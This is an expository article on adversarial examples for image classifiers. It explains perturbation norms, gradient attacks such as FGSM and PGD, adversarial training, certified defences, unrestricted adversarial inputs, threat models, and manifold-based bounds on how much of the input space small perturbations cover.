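# Adversarial inputs beyond small perturbations: coverage, diversity and what defences must withstand

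## What is an adversarial input, and why do most studies change existing data only slightly?

An adversarial input is an input that someone has chosen or built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. Email spammers have produced such inputs for decades, for instance by misspelling the words that filters look for, and malware authors rewrite their programs so that detectors classify them as harmless. Since the mid-2010s, most research has studied a narrower case, in which a researcher alters a correctly classified photograph too slightly for people to notice and a neural network then misclassifies it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported this effect, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) summarised their findings. On some datasets the altered pictures looked identical to the originals, and several networks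 with different designs and training data often misclassified the same altered picture.

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier receives a picture as numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image. Its developers fit it to labelled pictures, called training data, and then measure its accuracy on test data, which come from the same source but were not used for fitting. Many studies in this field use MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) or ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories).

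An answer can be called wrong only if there is a right answer to compare it with. For pictures, people are the only authority, so the true label of an input is the answer that competent human judges would give. People have already labelled the training and test pictures but not newly created ones, and much of the field's method follows from this difference.

### Measuring a small change

A grey image of four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), can be written as x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.90, 0.40). Suppose an attacker raises the second pixel by 0.03 and lowers the fourth by 0.04. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the three usual ways to measure such a change. The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, here 2. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change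 to any single pixel, 0.04. Researchers call all three measures norms, although ℓ0 is strictly a count.

The choice of norm matters, because the norms disagree about which changes are small:

| Change to the four-pixel image | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels, by 0.03 and 0.04 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| All four pixels, by 0.04 each | 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| One pixel, by 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
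| Every pixel moves one place right, the last wrapping to the front | 4 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

People would hardly notice the sideways shift in a full-size photograph, but *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that for most images it is a large change under any of these norms. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly.

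The ε-ball around x is the set of all inputs within a chosen distance ε of x, under a stated norm. Under ℓ∞, this ball is a box. With ε = 0.04, the first pixel of the example may lie anywhere from 0.16 to 0.24, the second from 0.46 to 0.54, and so on. The two changes of at most 0.04 per pixel fall inside the box, while the single bright pixel and the sideways shift fall outside.

The usual limits are tight. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. These limits allow changes of 8 and 4 steps on the 255-step scale that digital images use for each colour value. The ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An ℓ2 distance of 1.0, twice that limit, is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

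### Searching inside the ball

An attacker who knows the network's parameters θ can look for a bad point in the ball by calculus. Training relies on a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network's output on input x moves away from the label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the full ε in its harmful direction:

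x′ = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a linear model to explain why such tiny changes add up. If the model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight, and the weights have average size m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no pixel value moves by more than ε, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. The paper reports changing the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with an ε equal to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

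Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single leap with many short steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the ε-ball to the nearest point inside it. In the four-pixel example, let ε be 0.04 and α be 0.01, and suppose the gradient has signs (+, −, +, −). The first step produces (0.21, 0.49, 0.91, 0.39). The attacker then recomputes the gradient at this point, since the harmful directions may have changed, and takes another step. If the first pixel keeps increasing, it reaches 0.24 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 0.25, and the projection sets it back to 0.24. The attack succeeds if the classifier's label changes.

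Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard tool. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended at points far apart within the allowed range of changes, but with nearly equal losses. They conjectured, with good experimental support, that an attacker who relies on gradients alone is unlikely to do much better than PGD. They granted that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

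### Training against the attack, and proving that none exists

The most successful defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~D [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

D is the data distribution, from which training and test examples come, and E is the average over it. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change δ that most increases the network's loss on one example. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed examples. In practice, the developer does this adversarial training by taking a batch of training pictures, running PGD on each against the current network, updating the parameters on the results, and repeating.

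Researchers score adversarial training by robust accuracy, the share of test examples that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they have tried. In 2017, adversarially trained networks scored 89.3% on MNIST, with ε = 0.3, and 45.8% on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench catalogue at the 8/255 limit. That model scores 93.6% on unaltered pictures, 5.9 points below the best network without adversarial training.

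Testing a model against an attack gives only an upper bound on its robustness, because a better attack may succeed where that one failed. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given example, no perturbation up to size ε changes the model's answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) distinguish exact methods, which determine whether such a perturbation exists, from conservative methods, which either prove that none exists or are inconclusive. At the time, exact methods had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks.

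Interval bound propagation, a simple, conservative method, takes a box of inputs and computes a lower and upper bound on the value of every unit, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's final score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, the network classifies every input in the box correctly. The intervals widen from layer to layer, so the proof often fails for pictures on which the network is stable.

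Cohen and colleagues took another route, randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of the input with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added and returns the most frequent label. If the leading label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the answer is constant within the ℓ2 radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R comes to about 0.64. Since sampling can only estimate the two probabilities, the guarantee holds with very high probability and falls short of certainty.

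*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) shows how far proof lags behind testing by comparing two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit. The adversarially trained network kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard battery of four attacks, but the verification software could not prove that it classified any of the first ten pictures robustly within the time limit. The network trained for certification kept 36.69% accuracy under attack, with proofs for 35.84% of pictures, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one point. However, certification training reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 73.55% to 53.69%. A specialised architecture reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at the same limit.

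### The perturbed examples and the larger set around them

Both kinds of defence start from a picture that somebody has already labelled. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, wrote down exactly what this leaves out. Let I be the set of all digital images and O the part of it that looks realistic to people. Let o be an oracle that returns the true label of any image in O, a stand-in for the human judges. Let f be the classifier and T a set of test images inside O. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are then

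A_p = { x ∈ O : there is an x′ ∈ T with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

In words, x is a realistic image within ε of some test image x′. The classifier is right about x′, the true label is the same for both, and the classifier is wrong about x. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

A_u = { x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

which is every realistic image on which the classifier and the true label disagree.

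Every member of A_p is also in A_u, because A_p requires that x be in O and that o(x) ≠ f(x), and A_u requires nothing else. The reverse fails whenever the classifier misreads an image that is not near a correctly classified test image with the same true label. Song and colleagues illustrate the difference with a stop sign. An attacker can put stickers on an existing sign, or make a new sign in another font and size that drivers still read as "stop". More recently, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated pictures on which people largely agreed with one another, but four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers agreed with them at about the chance level.

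A_p also depends on the researcher's choice of test set, ε and norm, whereas A_u depends only on the classifier and the human judges. Even unrestricted inputs must be ones that people would label, so an image of static that the classifier confidently labels "lion" belongs to neither set. A_u does include every ordinary mistake, whether or not an attacker is involved. Such a mistake becomes an adversarial input, as Gilmer and colleagues use the term, when somebody finds it and supplies it on purpose.

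### What an attacker may do

Sets of images say nothing about who is attacking or why. For that, security researchers write a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, break down into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. The knowledge may extend to every parameter of the network (the white-box case) or only to the answers it returns to queries (black-box). Gilmer and colleagues sort the capabilities into five kinds of freedom:

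- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker receives a random example from the data distribution, and people must not be able to detect any change to it.
- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The attacker again receives the example but may change it in any way that keeps its content. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may submit anything that looks real to a human observer. Someone on a blacklist who has to pass both cameras and guards can wear any disguise that looks like an ordinary face.
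- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may build anything that carries the necessary content or payload. Spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run.
- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker may submit anything at all. A thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone has no onlooker to convince.

Their example of a content-preserving attack is an illegal boxing stream. The attacker wants to show a pay-per-view match to people who have not paid, while an automated system compares streams with the copyrighted original to shut copies down. The attacker can crop the picture, put a large background around it, or film a television screen. Viewers, who are in effect colluding with the attacker, notice the changes but accept them because they can still follow the fight. The attacker therefore has no need to keep ε small, and pirates do use large, obvious transformations.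 *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) also points out that designers of copyright detectors cannot assume that attackers will avoid changes such as rotating the image.

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty defence papers nevertheless used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random starting example and may add a perturbation of norm at most ε. Of the five kinds, these rules come closest to the indistinguishable perturbation, the only one for which they could find no convincing real attack. They made this part of their broader case against defences of this type.

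### Why small changes became the standard

Researchers favour small changes mainly because the changed input keeps the original's label, so nobody has to check it. If x′ is a photograph of a frog and x differs from it by a few brightness steps, x is also a photograph of a frog. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this by the precision of the data, arguing that a classifier has no good reason to react to differences smaller than those the image file can store. They described adversarial training as a way of getting labels for new points in which a rule that "copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human labeller. Song and colleagues did not start from a nearby original, so they had to ask five paid workers to label each image.

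Copying the original picture's label to the changed one works only while ε, the most each pixel may change, is small. Mądry and colleagues noted that an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale, although an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. No classifier could get such squares right, so the attack used in the test must have been too weak.

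The ball is also easy to search. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so gradients are available, and under ℓ∞ projecting back onto the ball only requires clipping. The boxing pirate's options (crop, reframe, re-film) have no obvious gradient or boundary, and there is no agreed way to list them all.

Small perturbations also make defences easier to compare. Once the dataset, norm, ε and attack are fixed, a defence can be scored by a single number, its robust accuracy, which anyone can recompute and try to lower. Bunzel counts 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, in four tracks that differ only in dataset, norm and ε. Carlini and colleagues defend this precision because a claim of robustness is often impossible to refute without a stated threat model. However, computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so each published figure depends on the strength of the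 attacks used to measure it, and later attacks have lowered many of these figures.

Researchers could study small perturbations without believing that real attackers keep inside ε-balls. According to Gilmer and colleagues, whose co-authors include Goodfellow, the 2014 paper posed the task as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder ones. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited" but still think it useful, because a network that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. They acknowledge that the reverse does not follow, so a network that withstands small perturbations may still fail against those attackers. *Position* (2025), a critique of adversarial research on language models, describes the toy problem as still largely unsolved.

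## How much of the space of adversarial inputs do small perturbations reach?

An attacker who may change existing pictures by at most ε can reach only the inputs inside the ε-balls around them. Volume is the simplest measure of how much this leaves out. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. If every value runs from 0 to 1, each possible picture is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions and a volume of 1. At the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the ball around a picture is a box no wider than 16/255 in any dimension, so its volume is at most (16/255)³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴. Even if the boxes around all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures did not overlap, they would together fill at most about 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹ of the cube.

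We can learn very little about adversarial inputs from this number. The cube has so many dimensions that even a box spanning 90% of the range of every colour value fills only about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of it. The bigger problem is that nearly all of the cube is coloured static, which has no true label for a classifier to get wrong.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how many dimensions the realistic part of the cube has. One of their measures, the participation ratio, roughly counts the directions in which a set of pictures varies substantially. For natural pictures of a single CIFAR-10 class it is about 10, and a second measure, based on distances between neighbouring pictures, gives about 20. They then adjusted random static until a standard network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. The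 results still looked like static, and their participation ratio was about 3,060.

Since each of these pictures began as static and needed only a small change, the high figure mostly means that almost any static is close to an image the network confidently classifies as a cat. Salvatore and colleagues argue that small perturbations work for the same reason. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. This correlation doesn't show which causes which, but in either case, results from static are a poor measure of coverage.

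### A tube around the realistic pictures

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proposed a more useful comparison. They assume that realistic pictures lie on a data manifold, a thin, lower-dimensional region of the input space, like a two-dimensional sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room. If the manifold has k dimensions and the input space has d, the codimension is d − k, the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. The estimates above give a codimension of more than 3,000 for a CIFAR-10 class.

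Their attacker may start from any point on the manifold, including pictures that nobody has taken yet, and change it by up to ε. The inputs within this attacker's reach form a tube around the manifold:

M^ε = { x : the distance from x to the nearest point of M is at most ε }

For the sheet of paper, the tube is a slab about 2ε thick. A classifier withstands this attacker only if it is right everywhere in the tube. But adversarial training searches only the balls around a finite set X of training pictures. The union of these balls is X^ε, so we need to know how much of M^ε it fills.

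Directions off the manifold matter because a classifier can label all the data correctly and still misclassify points just off the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks to separate two concentric circles, then added dimensions in which the data did not vary. As the codimension rose, the networks became steadily less robust on average. In codimensions 10, 100 and 500, at least 93% of the one-step attacks pointed within 10 degrees of a perpendicular to the circle. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, later proved that for two-layer networks, the gap between the dimension of the input space and that of the data does not affect accuracy on ordinary samples but makes a normally trained network more vulnerable to changes that lead off the manifold.

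### How much of the tube the training balls fill

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 5 puts an upper limit on the share of the tube that lies inside the training balls, under the ℓ2 norm:

vol(X^ε) / vol(M^ε) ≤ [ π^(k/2) · Γ((d−k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) ] · [ ε^k / vol_k(M) ] · |X|

Here |X| is the number of training pictures, and vol_k(M) is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold, which for the sheet of paper is its area. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers n.

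A ball of radius ε in d dimensions has volume π^(d/2) · ε^d / Γ(d/2 + 1). Multiplying this by |X|, the number of balls, gives an upper bound on vol(X^ε), because any overlap between the balls only reduces the volume they cover.

The second step bounds the tube's volume from below. At each point of the manifold, the tube contains a (d − k)-dimensional disc of radius ε perpendicular to the manifold. For the sheet of paper, these discs are short line segments through the page. The tube's volume is at least the volume of one disc, π^((d−k)/2) · ε^(d−k) / Γ((d−k)/2 + 1), multiplied by vol_k(M). To keep the discs from intersecting, the theorem requires ε to be at most the distance from the manifold to its medial axis, the set of points with more than one nearest point on the manifold. Dividing the first bound by the second gives the formula.

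Suppose that the manifold is a flat 10-dimensional patch with a volume of 1. Let the input space have 784 dimensions and the training set 60,000 pictures, as for MNIST, and let ε be 0.5. A flat patch has no medial axis, so the condition holds. The factors are:

- π⁵ ≈ 306
- Γ(388)/Γ(393) = 1/(388 × 389 × 390 × 391 × 392) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹³
- ε¹⁰ = 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻⁴
- |X| = 60,000

Their product is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the training balls fill at most two billionths of the tube.

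Balls around 60,000 well-spread pictures could cover nearly all of the patch itself, because their cross-sections with its 10-dimensional plane add up to about 150 times its volume. The uncovered volume is in the parts of the tube away from the patch. In 774 dimensions, half of a disc's volume is in the outermost 0.1% of its radius, so a typical point of the tube is almost exactly 0.5 away from the patch. At that distance, a ball centred on the patch extends only about 0.02 parallel to the patch, down from 0.5 at the patch itself.

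The figure of two billionths depends heavily on the assumptions, including the choice of norm. Halving each side of the patch would multiply the bound by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Under ℓ∞ the balls are boxes, and if the patch runs parallel to the pixel axes, they fill roughly the same share of the tube as they do of the patch, however high the codimension. Real images are unlikely to be arranged this way, but the ℓ2 calculation still can't be applied directly to the ℓ∞ limits that most studies use.

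### What it would take to cover the tube

The bound grows in proportion to |X|, so filling the tube in this example would take at least 30 trillion training pictures. Theorem 6 gives a similar result for flat patches and balls of radius 1. The number of balls needed to cover the patch depends only on k, while the number needed to cover the tube grows at least as fast as (d − k)^(k/2). With k = 10, doubling the codimension, d − k, multiplies this lower bound by about 32.

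However, a classifier can learn the tube without learning it ball by ball. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training picture, however far away that picture is. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared it with an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees correct answers only inside balls of radius r around the training pictures, where r is the distance from the manifold to the surface midway between the classes.

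Suppose every point of the manifold lies within δ of a training picture of its own class. A point in the tube is then at most ε + δ from a training picture with the right label and at least 2r − ε from any picture of another class. The nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore right throughout the tube if ε + δ ≤ 2r − ε, which simplifies to δ ≤ 2(r − ε). For the idealised method, the point must fall inside one of the balls, so δ ≤ r − ε. The nearest-neighbour classifier can therefore use training pictures spaced twice as far apart, as Theorem 3 states.

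In many dimensions, halving the spacing between training examples greatly increases the number needed. For two parallel flat patches, Theorem 4 shows that the idealised method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training examples as nearest neighbours, which is 32 times for k = 10 and 1,024 times for k = 20. This implies Theorem 2, which states that for some manifolds, another algorithm needs exponentially fewer examples than one guaranteed to be correct only inside the balls.

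An experiment on two parallel planes agreed with the theory. The training set had 450 points, enough for balls of radius 1 around them to cover both planes. Adversarially trained networks still failed against changes smaller than 1, and even smaller changes were enough as the codimension increased. A nearest-neighbour classifier made no mistakes. The networks improved with 6,498 training points but were still less robust than nearest neighbours with 450.

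The comparison on MNIST is less decisive. With a change of up to 0.5 per pixel, the attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network to 0%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% on the same pictures. But the attack had targeted the network. An attack that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it but not the network. A limit of 0.5 also allows an attack to turn any digit plain grey, so no classifier could keep 78% against the best possible attack.

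Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) later turned the idea into a training method in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*. They replaced each ball with a Voronoi cell, the set of all points closer to one training picture than to any other. The cells leave no gaps, and the size of the attack no longer depends on a chosen ε. The paper reports a significant improvement over the best existing results on MNIST and competitive results on CIFAR-10.

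### How far apart real pictures are

These theorems concern manifolds whose shape is known. For real datasets, researchers can at least measure the distances between pictures. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each test picture to the nearest training picture of a different class. They did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet categories into nine classes.

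This measurement alone does not show whether test pictures lie inside the training balls, since a test picture of a frog may be very close to a training picture of a frog. Yang and colleagues came closer to an answer by giving every picture a random label and again finding the nearest training picture with a different label. With ten classes, a test picture shares its random label with its nearest training picture only about one time in ten, so this second measurement usually finds the true nearest neighbour.

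| Dataset | ε | Smallest distance, real labels | Smallest distance, random labels | Mean distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 | 0.290 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 | 0.098 | 0.475 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.271 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 | 0.000 | 0.483 |

On CIFAR-10 with random labels, the smallest distance is about three times ε and the mean is about fifteen times ε. If even three test pictures had been within ε of a training picture, the chance that random labels would hide all three would have been about one in a thousand. Very likely, then, almost no CIFAR-10 test picture lies inside the ε-ball around a training picture. The balls around test pictures also don't overlap those around training pictures, with at most a few exceptions, because overlap requires a distance of no more than 2ε, or 0.062.

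Restricted ImageNet's smallest distance is zero because the dataset contains duplicates, but its mean distance is nearly 100 times ε. On MNIST, no test digit falls inside a ball around a training digit at ε = 0.1, but at least one does at ε = 0.3, the limit that Mądry and colleagues used.

Yang and colleagues concluded that if pictures of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the closest class is both accurate and robust to changes up to r. The closest two CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels are 0.212 apart, which suggests an r of about 0.106, more than three times the usual ε. So a classifier could in principle label every picture in the data correctly, even after any change of up to ε. The 0.106 estimate is optimistic, because unseen pictures might lie closer together than those in the dataset.

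By the same numbers, CIFAR-10 is far from satisfying the conditions of Theorem 3. With r = 0.106 and ε = 0.031, the nearest-neighbour guarantee requires every realistic picture to lie within 0.15 of a training picture, and the guarantee based on balls requires it to lie within 0.075. The average test picture is probably more than 0.4 from the nearest one. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a classifier may still be robust without meeting them, but its robustness cannot be due to training pictures that cover the manifold closely enough.

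### Robustness outside the training balls

Adversarially trained networks are partly robust in regions where they were never trained. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, such a network kept 43.51% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 0% for a normally trained one. The ε-balls around test pictures hardly ever overlap those around training pictures, so the network must have generalised from the training balls to the test balls. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used more computing power and better synthetic training pictures to raise the figure to 73.71%, under stronger attacks. They also found that people misread many of the attacked pictures that still fooled their network. Evidently some points inside the ε-balls have lost their original label, so not every point the balls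 cover is a valid attack.

The main weakness of the argument from volume is that real networks do not behave arbitrarily outside the balls. Theorem 5 describes where adversarial training searches for attacks. It implies failure outside the balls only if the network behaves arbitrarily there, a condition that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state openly.

Adversarially trained networks do perform much worse on attacked test pictures, however. Yang and colleagues' network was about 50 percentage points less accurate on them than on attacked training pictures. To find out whether a network could be robust on both, they also ran a related training method with the test pictures included, which would be cheating in a normal evaluation. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 99.99%, compared with 41.75% when the method had no access to the test pictures. The network therefore had enough capacity but lacked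 the right examples.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved that those examples are necessary in the worst case. In their construction, each input has many large features, each either +1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign gives the label. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature, but an attacker can erase it with a tiny change, so a robust classifier must work out the label from the large features. The rule connecting them to the label is arbitrary, so seeing the label for one combination doesn't help predict the label for another. A perfect robust classifier exists, but learning it requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features.

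Natural images are less difficult than this, but they also contain useful signals that are too faint for a robust classifier to rely on. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 pictures vary most, only about 2% of the variance remained, but a standard network still reached about 85% accuracy. Each doubling of the training set did, however, add about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 36/255. In the worked example above, a doubling would raise the bound on coverage only from two billionths of the tube to four billionths. Covered volume therefore predicts robustness poorly, even though the number of training pictures matters a great deal.

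*The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network succeeded more often on test pictures that were farther from the training data. Distance was measured from each test picture to its five nearest training pictures, using a network's internal features. The paper also tested MNIST digits after lightening the black background by a tenth of the brightness range and leaving white strokes white. An adversarially trained network read these digits as well as the originals, with 98.5% accuracy. But attacks on correctly read digits succeeded 82.5% of the time, up from 9.7%, even though the attacker could change each pixel by only 0.27 instead of 0.3. Counting the lighter background, the final picture could differ from the original digit by up to 0.37 per pixel. The network's robustness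 therefore extended to unseen digits, but not to changes slightly larger than the 0.3 limit used in training.

### Recognisable inputs outside the tube

Even the tube leaves out many inputs that people would recognise. If the data are ordinary photographs of frogs, the tube contains photographs that nobody has taken, each with changes of up to ε, but it may not contain a crayon drawing of a frog or a photograph with a wide coloured border. Song and colleagues' set of unrestricted adversarial examples includes any such picture that the classifier gets wrong. If people can recognise everything in the tube, the training balls fill an even smaller share of all recognisable inputs than of the tube.

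These calculations all measure shares of possible inputs, but a classifier's mistakes may not be evenly spread among those inputs. The balls could contain a much larger or smaller share of the mistakes than of the volume, and these calculations don't show which.

Volume also doesn't measure how likely or harmful an input is. Two pictures that differ by one brightness step are separate points, though for a defender they are the same attack. A stop sign with a few stickers on it may occupy a negligible part of the input space, but a driver is far more likely to meet it than almost anything else in the tube, and an attacker needs only one sign that works. Yang and colleagues wrote that small perturbations cover "only a small portion" of the possible attacks in applications such as self-driving cars, where the range of possible attacks is much wider than in benchmark datasets. This was a judgement,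 and they did not try to put a number on it.

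## How do perturbed examples stay tied to the original data?

Most studies compare defences by robust accuracy, which ties every attack to the dataset in three ways. The attack starts from a dataset image, keeps that image's label, and is scored as part of an average over the test set. Training adds a fourth tie, because the classifier has usually learned from ε-balls around images from the same source.

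Attacks that perturb pictures from a dataset miss whatever the dataset lacks. If it has no picture of a frog from below, they won't produce one. The perturbed pictures also keep the exposure and contrast of the originals.

Copying the original's label to the perturbed picture hides any change in what the picture shows, and such changes can happen even inside the perturbation ball. It also leaves researchers with no way to score a picture made from scratch, since there is no original to copy a label from.

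Average accuracy hides rare failures. If one test picture in a thousand shows a stop sign at dusk, a classifier that fails on all such pictures loses only a tenth of a percentage point. The average also measures robustness only against an attacker who has to accept a random picture. If a classifier has 70% robust accuracy, that attacker fails seven times in ten, but an attacker who can choose the picture can pick one from the 30% where attacks work and succeed every time.

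Training and testing a defence on data from one source doesn't show whether it would stay robust on data from another. All CIFAR-10 pictures come from the same collection of tiny web images, so a defence may depend on peculiarities of that collection without losing any robust accuracy on the test set.

### Changing the pixels but not the content

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) measured how much robust accuracy depends on a dataset's pixel values. They altered every image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 while keeping the content recognisable. They then trained new networks on each altered training set and tested them on the test set altered in the same way, so a mismatch between training and test data could not explain the results.

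Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, while CIFAR-10 pixels take values across the whole range. Ding and colleagues therefore made MNIST more like CIFAR-10 by smoothing, and CIFAR-10 more like MNIST by saturation. Smoothing replaces each pixel with the average of the s × s square around it, then keeps the brighter of the original and the average at each position. White strokes stay white and gain a grey border. Saturation pushes each pixel value x away from middle grey:

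x̂ = ½ + ½ · sgn(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 nothing changes. A pixel of 0.60 becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16, and as p goes to infinity every pixel becomes pure black or white in each colour channel. Values of p below 2 have the opposite effect, so at p = 1 the same pixel becomes 0.52.

| Version | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
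|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed, s = 2 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| MNIST, smoothed, s = 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed, s = 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original (p = 2) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
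| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, p = ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

The limit ε was 0.3 for every MNIST version and 8/255 for every CIFAR-10 version. Across the MNIST versions, the accuracy of ordinarily trained models varied by less than one point, while robust accuracy fell by 15 points. On CIFAR-10, ordinarily trained models stayed between 92.9% and 95.2% accuracy from p = 1 to p = 16, while robust accuracy rose from 33.0% to 79.4%. From p = 64 upwards the comparison is less fair, because ordinary accuracy also drops and the pictures have evidently lost information.

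Weak attacks could in principle produce such a pattern, but a method that proves robustness gave a similar one. Ding and colleagues trained networks with this method and measured certified robust error, the share of test digits for which it could not guarantee a correct answer. The error was 3.00% on black-and-white MNIST and 37.70% on the original.

If every pixel in an image of a digit is black or white (0 or 1) and the attacker can change each by at most 0.3, rounding each pixel to the nearer value restores the original image exactly. This defence doesn't restore grey pixels, which the original MNIST digits have along the edges of their strokes.

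Milder changes can also affect robustness. Gamma correction, a common exposure adjustment, replaces each pixel value x with x^γ. As γ varied between 0.6 and 1.4, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely. Two laboratories could therefore photograph the same objects, train in the same way and report different robustness because their cameras had different settings.

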